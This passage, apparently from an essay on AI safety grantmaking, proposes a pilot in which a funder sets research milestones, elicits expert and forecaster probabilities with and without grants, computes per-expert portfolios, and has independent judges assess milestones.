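A funder could test the method on a few million dollars across six agendas, each with two milestones due within two years. The researchers would propose the milestones, and someone with no stake in the milestones would rewrite them until they passed the clarity test. The rules would have to cover changes of direction, such as those the interpretability teams made.

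An interviewer would then ask each expert why each milestone might be missed, and look for reasons that come up in more than one agenda. The two or three most important would become shared assumptions, each with its own test. For each milestone, the experts would give the probability of success with and without the grant, both if the most relevant assumption is true and if it is false. That makes four probabilities per milestone and 48 in all, plus a few for the assumptions, which would take about half a day.

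Twelve to fifteen people would be enough if they had different views and interests. They should include researchers from each agenda and some of its critics. Critics are not hard to find, because Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists published critiques next to the names of the people doing the work. Outside forecasters with no stake in the grants would hear both sides and then estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold. Staff at AI developers would estimate how likely anyone is to use the results. Everyone would also answer test questions about experiments that are finished but not yet published.

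The funder would calculate the best portfolio for each expert separately before averaging any estimates. With the four honest answers in the last example, the best portfolio is A and C for two experts and A and B for the other two. A is in all four portfolios, so the funder could make that grant immediately, as belief dominance recommends. It could then spend part of the remaining money on testing the assumption before deciding between B and C.

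People, or tests fixed in advance, should decide whether each milestone has been reached. AI systems could help check, but Redwood Research warns that a reviewer's rating of AI-written work can be a surprisingly poor measure of how much progress the work represents. Twelve milestones would be enough to test whether independent judges could agree on which had been met, but too few to measure the experts' calibration, especially if several depended on the same assumption.
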